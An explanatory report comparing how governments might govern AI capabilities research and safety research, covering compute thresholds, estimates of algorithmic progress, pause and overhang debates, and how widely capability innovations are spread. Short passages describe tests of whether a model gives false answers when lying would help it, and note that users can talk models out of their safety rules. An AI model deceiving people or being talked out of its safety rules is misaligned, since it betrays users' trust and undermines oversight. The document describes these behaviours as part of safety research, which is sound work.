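# Governing General AI Capabilities Research, Compared with Governing Safety Research

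## What capabilities research and safety research are

Capabilities research makes general-purpose AI systems able to do more, or to do the same with less computing power or data. A general-purpose system handles many kinds of task, such as writing, programming and producing images, whereas an older AI product might only have filtered spam. Safety research is meant to make general-purpose systems reliable, understandable, controllable or aligned with what people intend, and the part concerned with intent is called alignment research. The large AI companies do both kinds of research, often on the same models. Governments and their advisers have begun to ask whether policy should slow capabilities research, speed up safety research, or attempt both.

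### Two examples of each

A better training method is a clear example of capabilities research. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numerical strengths of the connections inside it, to improve its outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026), a survey of the scientific evidence for policymakers, describes a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The developer gives a model problems whose answers a program can check, such as problems in mathematics or coding. The model produces many attempts, the program marks each one right or wrong, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make right answers more likely. Another method, distillation, trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly spent about $10,000 fine-tuning its V3 model on outputs from its R1 model, not counting the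 cost of V3's initial training.

Work on longer context windows is capabilities research too. The context window is the amount of text a model can process at once, including the user's question, any attached documents and the conversation so far. Most leading models use a mechanism called attention, which compares each piece of the text with the others. In its standard form, doubling the text quadruples the number of comparisons, so researchers look for designs that skip or compress some of them. Such designs could let a model that was limited to one chapter process a whole book.

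Testing a model for deception is one example of safety research. In one design, the tester asks the model a factual question when nothing is at stake, then asks it again after giving the model a job in which a false answer would help it succeed, such as selling a faulty product. The test doesn't change the model's capabilities, but comparing the two answers helps the developer judge when to trust it.

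Other safety researchers try to read a model's internal states directly. *Representation Engineering* (2023) is a well-known example. The researchers give a model pairs of contrasting prompts, such as honest and dishonest ones, record the activity inside the network as numbers, and look for a direction in those numbers that separates the two. They can then monitor that direction while the model works, or push the activity along it to change what the model does. *Representation Engineering* argues in an appendix that this work does not improve general capabilities "in any broad way", because it changes the model's behaviour while the underlying model stays fixed.

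*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) offered the whole field a questionnaire that asks researchers how their work improves safety more than it improves general capabilities. Its list of general capabilities includes efficiency, scalability, reasoning, planning, helpfulness and recursive self-improvement. The list is long enough that a good deal of work presented as safety research involves something on it, and the boundary between the two kinds of research is disputed. *Safetywashing* (2024), for example, criticises the habit of counting research as safety-relevant because a safety team released it.

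### Compute, data and algorithms

AI progress has three main inputs. Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. Data is the text, code, images and other material the model learns from. Algorithms are the methods, including the network's design, the training procedure and the techniques for using the model after training. Algorithmic progress occurs when better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability.

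Companies can buy compute, but new algorithms have to be discovered through research. A policy on capabilities research is therefore mostly a policy on algorithms, with some reach into data and perhaps chip design. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) argues that a lasting halt to AI development would have to cover compute, data and algorithms, because progress would continue through the other two if only compute were controlled. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants such a halt. Rationing chips to slow AI, rather than halt it, faces the same problem, because people can learn to do more with the chips they have.

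Developers combine these inputs in stages. In pre-training, a developer trains a model on enormous amounts of varied data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, to produce a "base model" with broad knowledge. Post-training, which includes both training methods described above, then refines the base model with less compute and more human labour. Running the finished model to get an answer is called inference. Some recent systems, called reasoning systems, write out intermediate steps before they answer, which takes more compute at every use. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and extra compute at inference, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more pre-training. Building a leading system from scratch still costs hundreds of millions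 of dollars.

The usual unit for compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one elementary calculation such as 3.5 × 7.1, to borrow the example in *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024). A count in FLOP gives the total work done in a training run. FLOPS or FLOP/s, which looks almost the same on the page, gives the speed of the hardware, and the two are as different as distance and speed. For most language models a rule of thumb gives the total well enough:

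training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

A token is a word or part of one. A model with 100 billion weights that learns from 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a common AI training chip, can do roughly 10^15 FLOP a second at its peak. Ten thousand of them working at half that speed would finish the run in about two weeks. The developer, or a regulator who knows the plan, can calculate this before training starts.

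A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, used 10^26 FLOP, and the European Union's AI Act uses 10^25. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and their verification, and distinguishes strict thresholds, above which training is prohibited, from regulated ones, above which a developer needs a licence or must accept monitoring. Only four of the eight proposals include figures. Their strict thresholds range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, so the most permissive would allow training runs a thousand times larger than the most restrictive.

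That spread reflects ignorance as much as disagreement. The lowest figure comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which sets its threshold low because, it says, nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities. (Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.) Its rule would prohibit a training run as large as the one for DeepSeek's R1, estimated at 4 × 10^24 FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) favours thresholds, but calls them a pragmatic but indirect proxy for risk and concedes that better methods would soon make any fixed number out of date.

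### Five things a government can do to research

A government can forbid research, attach conditions to it, require it, pay for it, or protect the people who do it.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues uses both prohibitions and conditional permissions. It forbids training above 10^24 FLOP, allows training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP if the coalition running the agreement approves and monitors it, and sets no requirements below 10^22 FLOP. The draft treats research in a similar way. Its term "restricted research" covers both controlled research, which is allowed under monitoring, and banned research. Conditions can be light, such as a duty to report that a project exists, or so heavy that few would bother to apply.

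Requiring research means making somebody do work they might otherwise skip. For example, a law could oblige every frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models of its time) to test each new model for deception and publish the results. Paying for research covers grants, prizes, public laboratories and free access to computing power. In *Preparing for Launch*, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, calls for public investment in technologies that help defenders more than attackers, arguing that too few projects now build them. Protection is the least familiar of the five. An outside researcher who probes a commercial model for faults may breach the company's terms of use and lose access or face a lawsuit, and an employee who reports a danger may lose a job. Legal protection against those consequences costs a government little and makes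 more people willing to do the work.

Writers on AI policy mostly propose forbidding capabilities research or attaching conditions to it, and requiring, funding and protecting safety research. This division has exceptions. Governments also fund capabilities research, often generously, and can slow a field by withdrawing that funding without making anything illegal. Protection can also help enforce a ban. Scher suggests anonymous channels for whistleblowers who report secret AI projects, and even asylum for their families.

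Still, the division matters because the two groups of measures fail in different ways. A ban may fail if even one capable group escapes it, whereas a grant program needs only one recipient to succeed, since others can then use the published result. Grants can fund the development of a good test for deception, but a government would still need requirements and conditions to make a company in a hurry run it.

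### What makes an activity easy to regulate

Some activities are much easier to forbid or control than others, and four properties account for most of the difference.

An activity is easier to regulate when few actors can do it. A regulator who can list every capable firm can write to them, visit them and notice when one stops communicating. It also helps if the inputs are expensive and visible. Scher and colleagues think limits on large training runs are practical to check because frontier development needs thousands of expensive, specialised AI chips. An experiment on a new training method may need only a handful of chips.

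Inspectors also have to be able to tell in advance which projects the rule forbids. They can measure a planned training run in FLOP, but they have no comparable measure for a research idea, and often even its inventor can't tell what it will be good for until the experiment is over. Scher catalogues 28 ways to check that nobody is doing banned research, but leaves open which research the ban should cover.

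Last, people must have weak incentives to break the rule. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) says that it is probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential. It adds that a fully effective ban would be extremely hard to achieve in a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance, at least for technologies that need no rare materials or large manufacturing plants. The passage covers three of the four properties.

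Ozone-destroying chemicals were a favourable case for regulation. A fairly small number of companies made them in large plants, the 1987 Montreal Protocol could list the compounds by name, and substitutes were being developed, so compliance became steadily cheaper. The ozone layer could also survive some cheating. Bostrom uses these chemicals as an example of a danger for which imperfect enforcement may be enough, and contrasts them with self-replicating machines released into nature, where a single breach could be fatal. The fewer violations a rule can tolerate, the more strongly the activity it governs must show the four properties. People who want AI research banned because they fear extinction therefore need a far tighter rule than people who would be content to slow it down.

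### Differential technological development

Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* that even where nobody can stop a technology, people can affect how fast technologies arrive and in what order. He thought they should try to delay the dangerous ones and speed up the useful ones, particularly any that make other technologies less hazardous. He called this differential technological development, and gave the example of promoting vaccines and sensors while delaying biological weapons. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) made it a formal principle. As reproduced in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (Betz, 2017), a map of the book's arguments, the principle is to slow dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster), and to speed up those that lower it, whether the risk comes from nature or from other technologies.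 The book also answers the objection that whatever is feasible will get built anyway. In passages quoted in *Differential technological development*, an online introduction to the idea, Bostrom replies that it still matters when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what context, and that funders can influence all of these by starting or stopping funding. Applied to AI, the principle implies that governments should delay capabilities research and advance safety research, on the assumption that the time gained is worth having. The principle doesn't by itself determine which technologies are dangerous. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting, because it could help against other threats, but Betz's map of the 2014 book lists the principle among the reasons for slowing superintelligence down.

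## How capabilities progress adds up and affects when advanced AI arrives

The case for governments slowing capabilities research depends on how much this would delay advanced AI. That depends on how fast algorithms improve and how their improvement combines with the growth of computing power. Researchers have measured algorithmic progress only roughly, and their central estimates range from about 3-fold to about 60-fold a year.

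### Measuring algorithmic progress

If developers can match last year's model with a third of the training compute, their methods have become three times as efficient. The cleanest way to measure such gains would be to train old and new designs side by side at modern scale, but this is very expensive. Most researchers instead estimate the trend statistically from records of models that different groups built at different times.

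The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, who used results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. Each model had a score for predicting text from Wikipedia or from the Penn Treebank, an older standard collection. The researchers started from a scaling law, a formula for how prediction error shrinks as a model gets larger and learns from more data:

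error ≈ A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that the researchers estimated from the data. They then treated N and D as larger each year, as though newer methods gave every model extra weights and data, and looked for the yearly increases that best matched the scores. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so multiplying the two increases gives a single figure for effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it.

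By this method, the compute needed for a given score halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the compute needed fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year, which later writers round to three. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a similar halving time of 9 months for image recognition, with an even wider interval. Both figures describe past progress, and the language-model data stop in 2023 and cover only pre-training, so they leave out the reasoning training that developers have since added.

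For newer models the old text-prediction scores are little use, and individual benchmarks soon become too easy. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale of capability. The team came from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Their formula is

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

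where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. To find k they needed models that differed in size but shared a training recipe, and they had enough data for only three such families, all generations of Meta's LLaMA. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

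The estimate of a factor of 6 per year is uncertain. Two of the LLaMA generations give factors of 4 and 5 per year and the latest gives 20, with a range of 1 to 50 once statistical error is included. The researchers distrust the 20 but found no good reason to exclude it.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a more direct method. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also produced the draft agreement to halt superintelligence.) For each of several capability levels, the author picked out the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them, and drew a line through them. On the median line, for models from 2023 to 2025, the compute needed falls by a factor of 16 a year. An average that gives more weight to the lines the author trusts most puts the factor at about 60. For the following year, he expected a factor of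 about 20, with an 80% chance that it would be between 2 and 200.

Trend lines fitted to so few points can produce absurd estimates. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay that reviews the whole literature, gives an example. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute, which extrapolates to a compute efficiency improvement of more than 200 million times a year.

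The MIRI figure also measures how fast the compute needed to repeat an existing result falls. Distillation greatly reduces that compute. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities for about 3% of the training compute. But distillation requires an existing model to learn from, so it does little to help a developer build something better than any existing model. The 16 to 60 range is therefore more useful for predicting how soon others can copy a leading model than for predicting when the next advance will come.

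The essay's author, who contributed to some of these estimates, guesses that the rate for all training is 10 times a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, and says his guess might differ on another day. One reason for the uncertainty is that the 2024 study assumed every developer has equally good methods at any given moment. That is plainly false, and the true rate might be as much as nine times slower. Developers also tune models to do well on benchmarks, and they rarely publish how much compute they spend on post-training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that the agreement among several well-known figures, which cluster around 3 or 4, may be a coincidence, because two of them concern the cost of training a model and another concerns the cost of running one.

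### How much came from a few ideas

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the steady flow of discoveries that a rate of 3 times a year suggests. They replaced the newer components of a small modern language model with older ones and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested came to less than a factor of 10. Adding other improvements from the published literature brought the total to less than 100, whereas the 2024 study implies about 22,000 for the same period.

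Gundlach and colleagues think the missing gains depend on scale. Before 2017, the standard design for language was the LSTM, a network that reads text one piece after another. It was then replaced by the transformer, which relies on attention instead. The researchers trained both designs at a range of small sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. If both trends continue to the training budgets of 2023, the LSTM would need 352 times as much.

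The other large gain came from dividing compute differently between model size and data. Researchers at DeepMind showed in 2022 that the two should grow together and that developers had been using too little data. At 2023 budgets, this change gives an improvement of about 3.7 times. Gundlach and colleagues can explain a total improvement of 3,360 times, or about 2.1 times a year. These two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply.

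Measured progress therefore depends on which older design is used as the baseline. Many recent models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only part of the network processes each token. These models seem to improve by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM as they grow, but their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays constant at about 2 times. A developer who uses the LSTM as a baseline can therefore record rapid algorithmic progress for years by training larger versions of the same design.

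The largest model in the experiments had only 29 million weights, so applying the results to 2023 training budgets means extrapolating across several factors of ten in compute. A better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap, and the study did not test data or post-training. Epoch AI finds the argument persuasive but not decisive, partly because models have improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily.

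Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026) gives further evidence for the importance of data. It compares changes in model design since GPT-2 with changes in open training data over roughly the same years, and finds that more of the improvement came from the data, although Patel and Han warn against a naive reading of that result. In 2019, a typical open collection held about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended. Newer collections draw on the whole web, and their builders train a separate model to predict which pages will be worth learning from. If the finding is right, a rule that restricts only work on network designs and training methods would miss much of the research that improves models.

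### A simple model of arrival

According to Ho and colleagues in the 2024 study, the compute that developers used to train language models grew about a million-fold between 2014 and 2023, and better methods were worth another factor of 22,000. Multiplied together, these give a growth in effective compute of about 22 billion. The same multiplication gives a rough way to think about the future. Write C for compute, A for the efficiency of methods and E for effective compute:

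E = C × A

If compute grows by a factor c each year and efficiency by a factor a, effective compute grows by c × a each year. The time needed for an M-fold increase is then

t = ln M / (ln c + ln a)

Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so this example uses c = 5, along with a = 3 from the 2024 study. It also assumes that advanced AI needs 1,000 times the effective compute of today's models. Nobody knows the real multiple, so the results are illustrations, not forecasts. If both inputs keep growing at these rates, the thousandfold increase takes about 2.6 years. It takes about 6.3 years if compute stops growing and about 4.3 years if algorithms stop improving.

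The answer changes a good deal with a:

| Yearly gain from algorithms (a) | Basis for the figure | Time if both inputs grow | Time if compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 3.0 years | 10.0 years |
| 3 | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.6 years | 6.3 years |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 2.0 years | 3.9 years |
| 10 | Epoch AI's best guess | 1.8 years | 3.0 years |
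| 20 | MIRI's guess for catch-up | 1.5 years | 2.3 years |

If algorithms stop improving, the time is 4.3 years regardless of what a was. When a is 3, freezing compute adds 3.7 years and freezing algorithms adds 1.7. When a is 10, freezing compute adds 1.2 years and freezing algorithms adds 2.5. The two freezes add the same amount of time when a equals c, at 5 times a year. Published estimates of a fall on both sides of 5, so a government that could freeze only one input couldn't tell from this evidence which to choose.

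The formula also gives the value of a single discovery. A method that makes training 1% more efficient brings the thousandfold point forward by ln 1.01 / ln 15 of a year, or about 1.3 days. Making 110 such discoveries in a year would triple efficiency if each kept its full value when combined with the others. In practice, improvements overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the changes they had tested one at a time, they got a gain of 7.9 times, while multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7.

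The transformer is at the other extreme. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that its benefit was 7.2 times, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 45.7. That equals nearly two years of algorithmic progress at 3 times a year. Because compute is growing as well, the gain would move the arrival date by only about nine months with c = 5. Although the transformer is the best-studied advance in the field, estimates of its benefit differ widely. Gundlach and colleagues get about 77 times at 2017 budgets.

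### Where the model fails

The formula treats compute and algorithms as independent, but they probably aren't. If some methods help only at larger scale, freezing compute also slows measured algorithmic progress. If half of the algorithmic gain (half of ln a) depends on growing compute, the 6.3 years in the example becomes 12.6. Gundlach and colleagues argue more generally that limits on compute, including legal ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

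Researchers also need compute to find out which ideas work. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good in small experiments but disappoint in large ones. Other ideas become useful only at large scale. Training a model to reason at length would probably have done little for GPT-2, but became very valuable for models the size of GPT-4. A laboratory without large clusters might therefore discard an idea as important as the transformer because it looks mediocre in small experiments.

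The model can also err in the opposite direction. AI systems that do AI research could raise *a* well above its historical level, and a stream of better data might keep progress going on a fixed stock of chips. The model doesn't estimate how likely either of these is.

It is most misleading for policy in treating each discovery as though nobody else would have made it. Suppose a researcher finds a 1% improvement and decides not to publish. Everyone else is 1.3 days behind where they would have been, but only until another group finds the same thing. If that happens before advanced AI arrives, the arrival date hardly moves. The same applies to larger discoveries. If the inventors of the transformer had kept it secret and another team had found it 18 months later, the field would have lagged and then mostly caught up. Some delay would have remained because other researchers would have started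 building on it later.

Rediscovery can be quick. DeepSeek nearly matched OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, within months and with less training compute, though possibly with help from distillation. Continued algorithmic progress is also almost impossible to reverse, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), which reviews developments that could take away governments' ability to restrain AI. Governments can't make thousands of people forget a method, even if they can seize chips, and each new method lets developers do more below any fixed compute threshold. One careful researcher or company therefore delays advanced AI very little by holding back. To delay it by years, nearly everyone who could make the same discovery would have to hold back.

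### Pauses and the overhang objection

The standard objection to a pause on frontier training, which seems the simplest way to restrain everyone, is that it creates an overhang, a stock of unused chips and known methods that allows a sudden jump when the pause ends. At the same illustrative rates, if governments banned large training runs for two years while chip factories and researchers carried on as before, developers could then draw on 225 times the effective compute they had at the start. In principle, they would reach the thousandfold point 2.6 years after the pause began, the same as without a pause. They would also have skipped the intermediate models that might have warned people of trouble.

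The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, warns that compute left idle under an international agreement could make AI development very fast once the agreement ended. Bostrom has also recently listed a compute overhang among the ways a pause can backfire. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites both and models the problem mathematically.

One reply is that the overhang comes from a badly designed pause. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would limit both training and research, and would track new chips into monitored data centres. Tracking alone doesn't stop the stock of chips from growing, so some hardware overhang would remain unless the parties also limited production. The research restrictions would address the overhang from research progress, and Barnett thinks governments would probably need some research restrictions of this kind for any restraint lasting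 more than a few months.

The jump might also be slower than calculated. If good methods come only from large-scale experiments, developers who have run none for two years would have fewer methods worth using and would need time to learn how to train models of a size nobody had tried.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* offers a less intuitive reply to the overhang objection. In its model, a powerful system creates some danger every month it exists, and more capable systems create more. A pause adds months of danger at the current level, but compute grows in the meantime, so the developer later spends less time at the most dangerous levels. In the worked example, the two effects cancel for a pause that begins in month 12.8, while an earlier pause lowers the total risk and a later one raises it. This result assumes that the danger of advancing rises only in proportion to speed. If it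 rises faster than that, catching up rapidly could add risk, and the overhang objection would apply again.

Some critics fear that a pause would last too long. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that governments would tend to extend a temporary moratorium by default, because nobody knows how to prove that a new system is safe or is likely to find out within six months. *AI pause will likely backfire* adds that enforcing a long ban could raise the risk of permanent tyranny. The fear of an indefinite pause is hard to hold at full strength alongside the fear of an overhang, since the overhang is released only if the pause ends. But a government that doesn't know whether a pause would end could reasonably fear either outcome.

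### If only one country stops

Scher and colleagues write that a pause by the United States alone "might buy around six months", because the nearest Chinese company would have caught up by then. They think an agreement between the United States and China, if not enforced elsewhere, would last a couple of years before a third party caught up. These are rough judgements based on how far each country's best models trail the leaders. The estimates cover only the time until a rival reaches the point where the Americans stopped, and the rival would still have to get from there to superintelligence.

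A follower six months behind may need more than six months to catch a leader that has stopped. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models such a follower, which learns partly from the leader's publications, products and leaks. In Gan's example, this learning supplies 81% of the follower's progress at first. There is less left to learn as the gap closes, so the follower takes 12 months to catch up. But a follower with as much compute as the leader would take only 4.4 months. Gan took the 12-month figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and used it as an input to the model, so it is not a measurement.

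Gan's analysis also shows how the advantage shrinks when both countries pause but their stocks of chips keep growing. A country that breaks the agreement at the start needs the full 12 months to catch up, while one that breaks it after two years needs less than six because it has far more compute. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the other country has to notice a violation and respond.

Opponents of a moratorium usually start with the case of one country stopping alone. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, has said a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) quotes that line and uses game theory to question its assumption that stopping is always against a country's own interest. Even Scher and colleagues, who are among the strongest supporters of a halt, think a country acting alone would gain only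 months.

### What the extra time is worth

Differential technological development treats delaying advanced AI as useful because safety research can catch up in the meantime. Suppose safety researchers need five more years to learn how to control advanced AI, and it will arrive in three. Governments could close the gap by delaying its arrival by two years, by making safety research go two-thirds faster, or by doing some of each. Delay can close the gap only if safety research is making progress.

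In Gan's model, safety research builds up a stock of knowledge that lowers the danger of every later system. With the numbers he chose, a year of safety research at its normal pace cuts the danger to about 36% of what it would otherwise have been. That figure comes from fitting the model to a scenario, so it isn't evidence that safety research really works that well. A pause that produces no knowledge doesn't lower the danger of later systems. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* finds that if compute isn't growing either, such a pause only adds exposure to existing systems.

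Even during a pause, safety research may not speed up much. Gan assumes that a developer at full speed spends half its compute on capability research and 5% on safety. A pause would free the compute used for capability research, but in his model quadrupling the compute for safety makes learning only 1.5 times as fast. In some of the work, each result depends on the last, so more calendar time helps more than more chips or more people.

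Researchers disagree about when a delay would be most useful. If safety researchers learn mainly by studying the newest models, a year's delay now would help less than a year's delay just before dangerous systems appear, when there is more to study. Scher and colleagues think waiting is dangerous because they expect the hardest problems to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. They note that developers still can't solve much easier problems, such as stopping users from talking a model out of its safety rules. They think a halt might need to last for decades. On that view, a six-month delay would help very little by itself, though it could give time to negotiate a wider agreement.

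How much a delay matters also depends on how soon advanced AI would otherwise arrive, and forecasts vary widely. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median dates for AI that can automate AI research range from 2028 to 2033. Ajeya Cotra's model originally gave a median of around 2050 for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly what people can. Critics said this date was more than a decade too late because the model underestimated algorithmic progress, and Epoch AI thinks her latest estimate is probably in the 2030s. Six extra months would lengthen the time left for safety research by a quarter if the dangerous systems were two years away, and by about 2% if they were due in 2050.

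## Why capabilities research is spread so widely

A researcher who withholds a discovery delays advanced AI only until someone else makes the same discovery. Many people could make it, because developing a new training method has usually taken far less compute than training a leading model with it. Companies have strong reasons to pay for this work, and the results spread quickly between companies and countries. Proving that a method works on the largest models is much harder, and only a few companies can afford to do it.

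### How much compute new methods needed

The most direct evidence on cost comes from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). Barnett, who works at MIRI, listed 36 pre-training innovations used in two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He chose these models because they were among the best open models at release and their developers had described the training in detail. The innovations include changes to the network's design, ways of splitting text into tokens, arithmetic that takes less computing power, and techniques for spreading one training run across many chips.

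For each innovation, Barnett used the paper that introduced it to estimate the total number of operations and the capacity of the hardware in operations per second. He got the total by adding up the training compute of every model in the paper, including variants trained to see which parts of a design matter.

Some projects need very few operations but a lot of hardware. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation. Researchers can check such a method without training a full model, since it gives the same result, but they may still need many chips to try it. Short tests of one scheme for spreading training across chips used hardware equal to about 480 H100s.

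Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under a cap on compute. If a government had limited each project to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, about half would still have been possible. A cap of eight H100s would also have ruled out only about half. At the price Scher and colleagues give, eight H100s cost roughly $250,000 in 2025, which many universities and start-ups could pay. Scher considers clusters of this size effectively undetectable because he knows of no method that could reliably find all of them worldwide. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

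The individual entries in his table suggest that caps might do somewhat more than this. A GPT-2-sized budget allows all nine innovations with negligible operations, but five of those needed more than eight H100s. If both caps had applied, only about a third of the 36 would have been possible. The newer innovations also used more compute. All eight from 2024 exceeded a GPT-2-sized budget, and seven of them used over 30 times that amount.

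Excluding projects with negligible operations, Barnett finds that the operations behind each innovation grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), and hardware capacity by a factor of 2.14 (1.44 to 2.76). Computing power per dollar grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so cheaper chips explain only part of the rise. If these trends continue to 2028, the median project would use about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP. Barnett thinks caps near those levels might slow algorithmic progress, and they would still be 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train the leading models of 2025.

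His figures leave out a good deal of the compute that went into discovering these methods. He counts only the experiments that researchers published with each innovation, which excludes failed attempts and most of the later work that tested the same methods on larger models. He also could not include methods that closed companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic developed and kept to themselves, and those companies often work at the largest scales.

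However, researchers may have used more compute than they needed, since a company with plenty of chips has little reason to use less. Under a cap, they could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner, or keep the same chips running for longer. Barnett thinks it plausible that strict caps would push researchers towards methods that take less compute to develop and suit systems that take less compute to train. Those methods would make the caps less effective.

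The effect of leaving out post-training is harder to judge. In the period Barnett covers, post-training generally took much less compute than pre-training, so experiments on it were probably cheaper. Developers have since spent more on post-training, so research on it may have become more expensive.

### A translation study on eight chips

The most influential innovation on Barnett's list, the transformer, was also one of the cheapest. Eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced it in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) to improve machine translation. Their design relied on attention instead of reading a sentence piece by piece, so chips could do much more of the work in parallel.

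Vaswani and colleagues trained the original transformer on about 4.5 million pairs of English and German sentences and 36 million pairs of English and French ones. On a single machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips, the standard version took 12 hours to train and the large version took three and a half days. Barnett estimates that all the experiments in the paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. The eight chips together had less than a tenth of the computing capacity of one H100, which could repeat all the experiments in less than a day at half its peak speed.

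Anyone who read the paper could see that the model translated well and efficiently. On English to German, the large version scored 28.4 on BLEU, a standard measure of how closely a machine's translation matches human ones, and beat the previous best by more than two points. The previous best came from several models working together, and even the standard version beat it with about a twenty-third of the training compute.

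It was much harder to foresee that nearly all leading language models would use the transformer. Vaswani and colleagues tested it on one task besides translation, working out the grammatical structure of English sentences, and it did well. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over older designs seems to grow with scale, so even a perfect measurement in 2017 would have understated its later value.

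An official who read the research plan in advance would have seen a translation study on one machine. The training used about 1/250 of the computing power at which the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues starts to require approval. That draft would also restrict research on methods, but it exempts work on specific applications that doesn't advance general abilities, and a translation project might well have qualified for that exemption in 2017.

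Important designs are easier to identify in hindsight than they were at the time. "Attention Is All You Need" compares the transformer with five earlier translation designs. One of them, a mixture of experts, is now also common in large models, and the other four are mostly of historical interest. An official looking at all six in 2017 would have had no obvious way to pick out the two that mattered. Scher and colleagues regard sudden advances like the transformer as a particular danger to an agreement because they may come with little warning. Steady progress would give governments time to see that their limits were becoming too loose.

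### How many people could contribute

Scher and colleagues put the number of people who might do this kind of research at anywhere from a few hundred to tens of millions, depending on how much skill the research takes.

| Group | Rough number | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to building the leading models | Hundreds | Common belief in the field, and one laboratory head's estimate of under 150 |
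| Technical staff at top AI companies | 5,000 | Contributor lists for six models, plus an allowance for other companies |
| People who attend top AI conferences | 70,000 | Attendance estimates |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million | Staff numbers at ten companies |
| People with at least basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions | Users of a model-sharing site and students of a popular online course |

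The evidence for the smallest number is weak. David Luan, then head of Amazon's artificial general intelligence laboratory, said in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust "with a giant dollar amount of compute" to develop a leading model. He was judging who could run a very expensive project, which takes much more than having one useful idea. The evidence for the figure of 5,000 is stronger. The contributor lists for models such as GPT-5, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 add up to 2,708 names, and Scher and colleagues roughly doubled this because companies such as Anthropic and xAI don't publish enough detail for their contributors to be counted.

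Barnett's table provides a check on these numbers because it records where successful ideas came from. Companies produced 29 of the 36 innovations, and universities produced the other seven. One of the seven was byte-pair encoding, a way of splitting text into tokens that both Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 use. The researchers who introduced it had about a fortieth of the capacity of one H100. The innovations came from seven countries: the United States, China, Britain, France, Germany, Canada and Singapore. The Chinese share is probably too high, because developers tend to cite their own work, as Barnett warns, and five of the 17 innovations he lists for DeepSeek-V3 were DeepSeek's own.

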